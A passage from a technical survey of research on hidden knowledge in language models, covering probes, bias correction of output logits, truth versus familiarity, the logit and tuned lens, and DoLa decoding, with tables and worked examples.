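The probe learns from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores involve no training, so the probe might supply some facts itself. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set and, for marriages, also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. A linear probe trained on 500 marriages could hardly work out the spouses of unrelated people.

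*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about passages in the corpus and compared them with questions about events after the models' release. Linear probes scored 71 to 83 out of 100 on the corpus questions but only 51 to 64 on the later events. If the answers came from the probes rather than the models, the scores should have been about the same on both sets.

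The comparison is imperfect. Ye and colleagues kept a question about later events only if three models each failed an open-ended version of it in all 11 attempts. This removed facts the models might have learned early or been able to infer, but it also made the remaining questions unusually hard. When the prompt included five worked examples, the probe for the largest model reached 70 on one of the two sets of later events.

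A second concern is that probes may detect the form of an answer rather than whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested probes on the hidden states of models that wrote out conclusions to logic problems. The probes seemed to detect the correct conclusions, but a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did as well or better. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, so anyone could spot them without the hidden states.

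Short names contain fewer clues of this kind, but a probe could still rank "BMW engines" lower just because it isn't the name of a company. The comparison between "Volvo" and "BMW" is harder to explain this way. A classifier trained only on the answer text would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the candidates' form.

The study also used a single wording for each question, although the definition of K averages over all paraphrases. A model might easily produce some facts under one wording that look hidden under another, as happened with many facts in the WikiProfile benchmark. Scoring so many candidates took so much compute that Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question and no model larger than 9 billion parameters. Their percentages can't be applied to current frontier models.

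### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so a failure to produce that answer can't explain a gap between a probe's choice and the model's. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) measured this gap on 11 sets of questions.

Park and colleagues trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the point where the model is about to name an option. A "knowledge probe" predicted the correct option, and a "prediction probe" predicted the option the model would choose. Because some models favour a particular position or letter, they tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that gave the most balanced choices. The table shows how often the models were right and how many percentage points the knowledge probe added.

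| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
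| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own is large on questions about misconceptions and stereotypes, and almost absent on most tests of ordinary knowledge. On TruthfulQA, it also appeared in larger and newer models. Qwen3 14B chose the right answer 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for its probe. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 56.5 percent and 78.7 percent.

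Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they encode because they prefer to give a definite answer. About half the BBQ questions can't be answered from the information given, so the correct choice is "undetermined". Llama chose this option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the test, compared with 38 to 51 percent for the probe.

The probe may also outperform the model because, unlike the model, it trains on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmark. From these it can learn that "undetermined" is often correct, or that the less popular claim tends to be correct on TruthfulQA. Directions learned on one benchmark mostly transferred poorly to others, as expected if each probe had partly learned patterns specific to its own benchmark. Some did transfer, for example from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age, so these patterns probably don't explain the whole gap.

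The two probes also read different directions in the hidden state. In the late layers, these directions were almost perpendicular, at angles close to the 88.7-degree average for random directions. A change along one would have almost no effect on the other, so a hidden state can strongly indicate both the correct option and that the model will choose a different one. In Llama, the angle was wider on benchmarks with larger gaps (a rank correlation of 0.98 across eight benchmarks). The same trend was weaker in Qwen and not statistically significant.

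The tiny gaps on knowledge tests seem to conflict with the 40 percent gap in *Inside-Out*. Listing the options could explain part of the difference, because the model then doesn't have to recall the answer. That can't be the full explanation, because P(True) also presents the answer and still trailed the probe. The facts were also very different. The models answered between 55 and 91 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, but only about a fifth of the *Inside-Out* questions, which covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The right answer also had only two or three listed alternatives to beat on the knowledge tests, which is much easier than beating 200 that were plausible to the model itself.

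### Answers that win whatever the question

A model can rank its options sensibly and still give the same answer every time. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" to all of them, but only half followed, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

They measured how well different scores separated valid from invalid conclusions by the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scored higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. This measure resembles K but compares answers to different questions. A linear probe reached 0.964, but the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" alone reached 0.887. That difference was higher for valid conclusions but positive for invalid ones too, so greedy decoding always picked "yes". Subtracting one constant from it raised accuracy to 81 percent, and putting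 four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the logit difference.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, and that a badly placed threshold keeps it out of the model's answers. This applies to studies that compare a probe with the model's final answer, but it doesn't explain the main result of *Inside-Out*. P(True) is calculated from the same kind of logit difference, and K depends only on the order of the candidates' scores. Moving the threshold subtracts the same constant from every score, which leaves the order unchanged, so a better threshold would not raise K for P(True) or narrow the gaps of 14 to 57 percent.

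With three or more possible answers, a model can have a different bias toward each, and correcting these biases changes the ranking of the answers. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, studied this in Qwen3.5 models on logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", each correct for a third of the problems. They scored each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, including a closing tag. On a test with unfamiliar vocabulary, the 9-billion-parameter model gave "unknown" the highest score in 999 of 1,000 cases. It was right a third of the time, while a probe at the point just before the answer was right 83 percent of the time.

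Yan and colleagues then added a fixed number to the score of each answer. They chose these numbers without seeing any correct answers, so that the model would pick each option about equally often on a separate set of problems. Only the differences between the three matter, which leaves two free numbers. One problem whose correct answer is "true" shows the effect:

| | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
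|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the model | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Number added | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Total | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

Originally, "unknown" scored 2.40 higher than "true", which made it about 11 times as probable. After the correction, "true" scored 0.85 higher than "unknown". The correction is the same for every problem, so it can't contain any information about this one, and the evidence for "true" must already have been in the original scores.

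Across the whole test, the correction raised accuracy from 33 to 60 percent, fixing 371 wrong answers and making 102 right ones wrong. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, accuracy rose from 33 to 68 percent, and choosing the corrections with 25 problems worked almost as well as with 1,000. Balancing the answers can't produce such gains by itself. On the ProofWriter problems that a simple word-matching program got wrong, the corrected model was right 65 percent of the time. When Yan and colleagues shuffled its answers among those problems, accuracy was about 30 points lower. The output layer could evidently express the right answers, since a correction of two fixed numbers recovered so many of them.

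The correction made no reliable difference to two Pythia models, and none to Qwen3.5 9B on another test where its answers had not collapsed. It also requires a good estimate of how common each answer should be. Even where it worked, the model reached only 60 percent, well below the probe's 83 percent. The remaining gap could come from information lost from the scores, or from the probe's training on labelled examples.

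These were all logic problems, but factual questions may involve similar biases. Gemma might give "BMW" a higher probability than "Volvo Buses" partly because it gives famous company names higher probabilities whatever the product. Researchers could test this by taking each candidate's average log-probability over many other questions about manufacturers, subtracting it from the candidate's log-probability for the B58, and recalculating K. The adjusted score would still be external, so if its K came close to the probe's across the whole set of questions, much of the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* would be available from the output probabilities.

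## Whether hidden states track truth or only familiarity

A ranking probe compares several answers to one question, while an error-detection probe predicts whether a single statement or answer is true. The second kind could do well by detecting only familiarity, since models are right more often about familiar subjects, but it would then miss confident mistakes about those subjects.

### Telling true statements from false ones

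Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal sign of whether a statement is true, because a statement's truth affects what text comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones using the hidden states of two open models as they read each statement, and tested it on topics missing from its training data. At the best layer, it labelled 71 percent of statements correctly for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

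The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated. Its accuracy was between 56 and 64 percent, depending on the layer, and it labelled about 70 percent of the sentences true. Raising the threshold for "true" improved accuracy to between 65 and 71 percent. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe might label any plausible sentence true.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results closely but pointed out that some of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could classify that sentence as false just because its words rarely go together. They built harder tests from false statements to which the model assigned fairly high probability and from the model's own answers to questions. Probes still had difficulty with text the models had written.

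### Reading the hidden state at the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal by training linear probes on the hidden state at the words that make an answer right or wrong, instead of at the end of the response. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the only such word is "Hartford". They used another language model to locate these words. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets.

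The table gives the AUC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pronoun questions come from Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes.

| Score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, mathematics |
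|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer does best in every column. On trivia, however, the probe at the end of the question reaches 0.76 and 0.77. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so this signal can't come from checking a finished answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

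Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to most others. Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5, and this made transfer look better than it was. Scoring answers by their lowest logit, which requires no training, usually worked about as well as using a transferred probe. Probes did transfer between datasets that require similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. This pattern is evidence against a single direction in the hidden state that marks truth for every kind of task.

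Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers to each question, which improved accuracy on all three tasks in the table. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of trivia questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. Because that group was defined this way, the most common answer is almost always wrong, and a rule that sometimes picks another answer will seem to do well. The gain across all questions is smaller, but it is better evidence that the hidden states sometimes favour a right answer when the output favours a wrong one.

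### Calibration as a rival explanation

A correct probe and a wrong output don't necessarily mean that the model encodes the right answer but gives another one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) measured the confidence of the probe and the output when they disagreed, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of two-choice questions.

In the paper's opening example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a 70 percent probability and "no" 20 percent, while a probe gives "yes" a 90 percent chance of being wrong. Confident disagreements like this were rare on two of the three question sets. More often, the probe or the output was unsure. The output was often confidently wrong while the probe was nearly undecided. The probe and the output also did well on different questions, so averaging their probabilities beat the probe alone in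 four of six cases.

The probes were much better calibrated than the outputs, meaning that answers they rated 70 percent likely were right about 70 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to this. But when there are only two possible answers, better calibration improves accuracy only if it moves the probability of some answers across 50 percent. Lowering a model's confidence in "yes" from 90 to 60 percent, for example, leaves its answer unchanged.

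A bias toward one answer could shift many questions across that line. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's output was right 50.4 percent of the time and the probe 71.0 percent. Accuracy that close to chance might largely reflect a preference for "true" or "false", just as the very small Qwen model answered "yes" to every logic problem. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset and expect that a better one would substantially change the CREAK results. On the other two datasets, the probe was 0.7 and 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-J's output.

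The probe also had the advantage of labelled training examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, the fine-tuned model's output scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on the original model on two datasets, and 1.7 points lower on the third.

Calibration is a weaker explanation for the results of Orgad and colleagues. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adjusting the output's confidence without changing that order would leave its AUC at 0.75 on Mistral's trivia answers, compared with 0.85 for the probe. Training the probe on labelled examples could still account for part of that gap.

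### Mistakes that follow a real association

Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to recognise different kinds of error on trivia questions. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, but did much worse on those where the model kept repeating one wrong answer, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.67.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason by distinguishing two ways a model can get a birthplace wrong. A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland because that is a plausible city. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu, because he has a real link to Chicago and the two names often appear near each other.

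Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They then stopped the models' attention from bringing in information from the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if this change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

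Associated hallucinations resembled correct recall in other ways too. Disturbing the hidden states at the subject's name, or at the last token, affected both in similar ways. At layer 25 of Llama, the hidden states of unassociated errors formed a cluster of their own, while those of associated errors overlapped with those of right answers. This overlap makes associated errors hard to detect, as the AUC scores show:

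| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

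The last row is the strongest evidence for familiarity. Page views contain no information about whether a particular answer is right, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. They fail to detect associated errors, which mostly concern popular subjects.

A probe's overall score can hide its weakness on associated errors. These errors make up 16 percent of Llama's mistakes, so a single probe that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUC of about 0.89. Among the most popular subjects, the share of associated errors is about 29 percent.

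The grouping is cruder than the two examples suggest. Because the cut-off is the average for right answers, some right answers fall below it and would have counted as "unassociated" if they had been wrong. The detectors may partly pick up the dependence on the subject's name that Cheang and colleagues used to form the groups. The score of 0.69 is still above chance, so the hidden states contain some sign of an associated error. The last-token probe used only the final layer, while Orgad and colleagues often got the best results from middle to later layers, so a different layer might improve the score.

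Cheang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new ones, but it also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 percent of new ones.

### When the model endorses a wrong answer

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to predict whether the model would judge an answer correct, which usually agrees with the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the model's judgement from the truth by finding cases where they conflict. In one example, a model answers 197 for 14 × 14 and, when asked whether this is correct, gives "yes" a probability of 0.86.

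A toy calculation shows why such cases matter. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to one number in the hidden state and a wrong answer subtracts 1, while the model's approval or rejection adds or subtracts 2 from another number. A probe trained only on cases where truth and judgement agree compares average states of (1, 2) and (−1, −2). If its weights are the difference between them, (2, 4), it gives these scores:

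| Answer | Hidden state | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the model approves | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong, but the model approves | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| Right, but the model rejects it | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Wrong, and the model rejects it | (−1, −2) | −10 |

The probe classifies all its training cases correctly, but it ranks the wrong answer that the model accepts above the right answer that the model rejects.

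Lu found the same reversal in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. He took directions from mathematics answers and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. Even a direction based on all the right and wrong answers, without information about the model's judgements, ranked wrong answers the model had approved above right answers it had rejected in most pairs, with the share ranging from 57 to 87 percent across the eight tests. A separate direction that Lu estimated for correctness also ranked these conflicting answers the wrong way round in all eight.

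The test is deliberately hard because it includes only answers that the model confidently misjudged, so any probe that relies on the same evidence as the model's judgement will fail. Lu doesn't estimate how common such answers are, and he tested only directions calculated from average hidden states. His results also seem to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where probes ranked answers better than P(True), a numerical measure of the model's own judgement. Those probes may have detected something beyond that judgement, or only a less noisy version of it.

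### A model's own states against another model's

If a model has private information about whether it will answer correctly, its hidden states should predict this better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each probe used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were not consistently better predictors than another model's.

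However, on factual questions, two models are both right or both wrong about 80 percent of the time. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success from Gemma's hidden states would therefore also predict Llama's success about 80 percent of the time, with no information from inside Llama. Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because training only on disagreements would teach a probe to predict the other model's success and then reverse the prediction.

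On these questions, a model's own states did better than rival models' states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5 percent of the gap between the best rival's AUC and a perfect score of 1, a small difference in absolute terms. In a follow-up that added a larger model as a rival, the three original models' own states led by 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on trivia questions, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best rival's. These scores are averages over all the layers tested, and the lead was mostly larger at the best layer.

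Part of the lead may come from the rival probe's errors. A probe that has learned to predict Llama's success from Gemma's will be wrong whenever one model is right and the other is wrong, which lowers its score even if Llama's own states reveal little. But the probe can only learn this if Gemma's states contain a signal specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence that such signals exist.

In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage even on disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored. In the factual tests, the advantage appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers and then grew. But the probes used only the question, so the private signal reflects how likely the model is to recall the answer,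 which is closer to familiarity than to a judgement that a particular answer is true.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The only way to learn this control task is to memorise the label of each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

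| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unnatural because, for example, "love" would always have to be a noun or always a verb.

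High selectivity does not show that a probe detects truth rather than familiarity. Random labels are unrelated to both, so a probe that detects only familiarity would also be highly selective. The claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question is therefore too strong for truth probes.

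A more useful control preserves only the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUC in the Llama model tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model.

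Comparing right and wrong answers to the same factual question, as K does, removes the effect of the question's familiarity. The model may still have a stronger association with one answer than with another, and this comparison doesn't control for that.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a failed truth probe is also ambiguous, because a different linear probe might still recover the truth. If the model was told to give the true answer in all the probe's training examples, the probe can't learn to distinguish the true answer from the one the model was told to give.

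### Changes that leave the fact alone

If hidden states represented a fact independently of its wording, a spelling mistake or an unusual word order should make little difference. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on true and false statements after adding typos, negating them, reordering their clauses or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from using a probe on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

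On the simplest statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96, but their scores fell as changes such as typos made the statements less probable under the model. This happened for all the models tested, and also on questions that the model answered correctly. P(True) declined more steeply than the probes did, so the weakness isn't limited to methods that read hidden states. Some of the decline is unsurprising, because a typo in a name can make it unclear whom a statement is about. But the overall pattern suggests that the separation between true and false statements depends partly on how familiar the wording is.

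Extra text in the prompt can also make truth harder to read from hidden states. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) plotted hidden states for answers written with and without retrieved documents. The states separated clearly by whether documents were present, but not by whether the answers were correct. A two-dimensional plot can hide a weaker signal that a probe would find, so the paper's transfer test is more informative. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, an existing type of probe trained without documents had an AUC of 0.673 when documents were present. The paper's own gradient-based probe, designed to be less sensitive to such changes, reached 0.842.

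### From "a probe can tell" to "the model knows"

An error-detection probe can correctly flag an answer as false without showing that the model encodes the true one. If it flags "Portland" as a false answer for Brenda Johnston's birthplace, that is probably because the model has stored almost nothing about her. In that case the probe has detected a lack of knowledge rather than hidden knowledge. So even the high AUC scores for unassociated errors are not evidence that models give false answers to questions whose true answers they encode.

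The evidence that a model encodes a fact is much stronger when a probe scores the right answer above a wrong one for the same question, as in Orgad and colleagues' selection test and in *Inside-Out*. If the probe was trained on other questions and the form of the answers doesn't explain the difference in scores, the information that favours the right answer probably comes from the model. By the decoding test, the model then encodes the fact. This doesn't show that the model represents its own answer as false, or that it would give the right one if asked differently.

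Associated errors are the hardest test of this inference, and the error about the Volvo B58 may be one. The name "B58" is strongly linked to BMW, yet the probe ranked both Volvo answers higher. Applying the attention test of Cheang and colleagues to all the wrong answers in *Inside-Out* would show whether the probe does this regularly. If its advantage disappeared on associated errors, most of the hidden knowledge it found would concern questions where the model was guessing, rather than questions where a strong false association kept the model from giving a true answer it had stored.

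## Reading predictions at earlier layers and using them to decode

The logit lens shows which token ranks highest at each layer, so unlike a probe that scores proposed answers, it can find a correct answer that nobody proposed. Researchers have used these readings to look for the layer where a correct answer stops ranking first, and to design decoding methods that might recover it.

### Raw readings and the tuned lens

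The logit lens can miss information that an earlier layer holds in a different format. For example, the hidden state halfway through the model might always contain a large component that later layers remove. If this component adds 4 to the logit of "the", the lens might give 5.0 for "the", 2.5 for Olympia and 2.0 for Seattle. "The" would then rank first for almost every prompt. Subtracting the 4 leaves 1.0 for "the", so Olympia ranks first.

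The tuned lens learns corrections of this kind. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a list of numbers $b_\ell$ that convert the hidden state before the output layer reads it:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training brings $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final output distribution without changing the model. It requires ordinary text but no information about which statements are true.

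The tuned lens learns to predict the model's eventual output, right or wrong, and it may learn shortcuts for doing so. If a prompt ends in "It is" and the model often continues with "not", the lens can give "not" a high probability at the first layer from those last words alone, even if the model hasn't determined its answer by that layer.

### Right answers that appear and then disappear

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, applied both lenses to facts that a model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

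For each kind of fact, they measured how often a token ranked first or in the top five at each layer before the output. The table gives the percentages at the layer where these were highest, averaged over all kinds of fact.

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gives it | 77.6 | 93.2 |
| Right answer, when the model's output is wrong | 31.3 | 56.7 |
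| The wrong output | 68.0 | 92.7 |

When the model went wrong, the right answer usually wasn't the top prediction at that layer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors are failures to retrieve the fact. In a minority of cases, the right answer was about as probable in the middle layers as in a successful recall, but later layers lowered its probability. The feed-forward parts of the layers contributed more to this drop than the attention parts. In a sample of about 200 errors, only around half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant, like the reply about Barrow. The 31 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often false answers displace true ones.

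The two lenses give different results for when wrong outputs form. In the raw readings, wrong outputs appeared only in the last two layers. With the tuned lens, they appeared before layer 20, earlier than right answers, which appeared around that layer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model starts guessing in the early layers and never retrieves the fact. A simpler explanation is possible for the Barrow example. The word "not" often follows "It is", so the tuned lens could have learned to predict it without relying on the model's later computation.

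Still, the curves differed enough between right and wrong outputs for a classifier to tell them apart with 88 percent accuracy. This may not work for confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to which models gave an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the final prediction became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 27.3 on average when it was right and from layer 28.4 when it was wrong. An answer that emerges late is therefore not necessarily false.

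### Ottawa in English, Toronto in Chinese

The clearest examples of displaced answers come from multilingual models. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model then answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

Their test set has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and they tested each model only in the languages it supports. They graded complete answers because a correct first token is an especially unreliable sign of a correct answer across languages. In Chinese, "South America" and "Antarctica" start with the same token, and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, answered "South America" when asked for the location of the Vinson Massif, which is in Antarctica. The facts that Llama 2 answered correctly in English overlapped by 89 percent with those it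 answered correctly in Spanish, but by only 62 percent with those in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues traced the rank of the right answer in the prompt's language and in English. In Llama 2, both began to rise at around layer 12. After layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the prompt's language kept rising. Hidden states for the same question in different languages were most alike in the middle layers, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. To check whether this similarity only reflected the type of question, they compared "the capital of Canada" in one language with "the capital of Spain" in another. From layer 12 onwards, similarity dropped for such pairs but stayed high for matching questions, so the shared representation seems to include the particular answer.

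In the Ottawa case, the decoding test indicates that the model encodes the fact, and the error arises when the last few layers convert it into Chinese. That conversion also requires the Chinese name for Ottawa. If the model has barely learned the name, the error is partly a vocabulary gap and not purely a failure to use a stored fact. Asking the model to translate "Ottawa" would help to separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues also built a linear shortcut that bypasses the final layers. It improved both accuracy and consistency between languages, which supports the view that the final layers sometimes damage an answer that was already available. However, both models are old and small, and Llama 2's training text was about 90 percent English.

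### How DoLa works

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", assumes that the right answer is still gaining probability at the final layer, rather than having been lost along the way. Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA 7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. For words such as "was" and "the", the early-exit distribution had nearly settled by the middle layers. For "Soyinka" and "1986", it was still changing in the top layers. They took this to mean that the upper layers add factual knowledge, and they designed DoLa to amplify what those layers add.

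At each token, DoLa first measures how far each candidate early layer is from the final one. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. DoLa selects the layer with the largest divergence. It considers only the even-numbered layers within one range, such as the upper half of the stack, and researchers choose that range for each task using a validation set.

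Next, DoLa discards tokens that look implausible at the final layer. A token survives only if its final probability is at least α times that of the most probable token, with α normally set to 0.1. Each surviving token then gets a new score, the logarithm of its final probability divided by its probability at the selected early layer:

$$F(v) = \log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_{\text{early}}(v)}$$

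A softmax turns these scores into the probabilities that DoLa uses for decoding.

In the running example, suppose the selected layer gives logits of 4.8 for Seattle, 1.5 for Olympia and 2.0 for Spokane. Seattle already has the highest logit at this layer, and Olympia's logit rises only in later layers.

| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final logit | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Final probability | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
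| Early logit | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Early probability | 0.911 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| Log-ratio | −0.31 | 2.19 | discarded |
| Probability under DoLa | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0 |

The plausibility cut-off is 0.1 × 0.667, or 0.067, so DoLa discards Spokane. Olympia's probability grew about ninefold between the two layers while Seattle's shrank, so contrasting the layers raises Olympia from 0.300 to about 0.92. The cut-off matters more in a real vocabulary. Without it, a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have a log-ratio of 6.9 and would beat Olympia.

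The outcome depends entirely on what the early layer looks like. With the same final logits, two other early layers give very different results:

| Early layer | Early probabilities (Seattle, Olympia, Spokane) | Divergence from the final layer | Seattle under DoLa | Olympia under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia has yet to rise | 0.911, 0.034, 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| All cities equally likely | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
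| Olympia leads and later loses | 0.359, 0.592, 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.786 | 0.214 |

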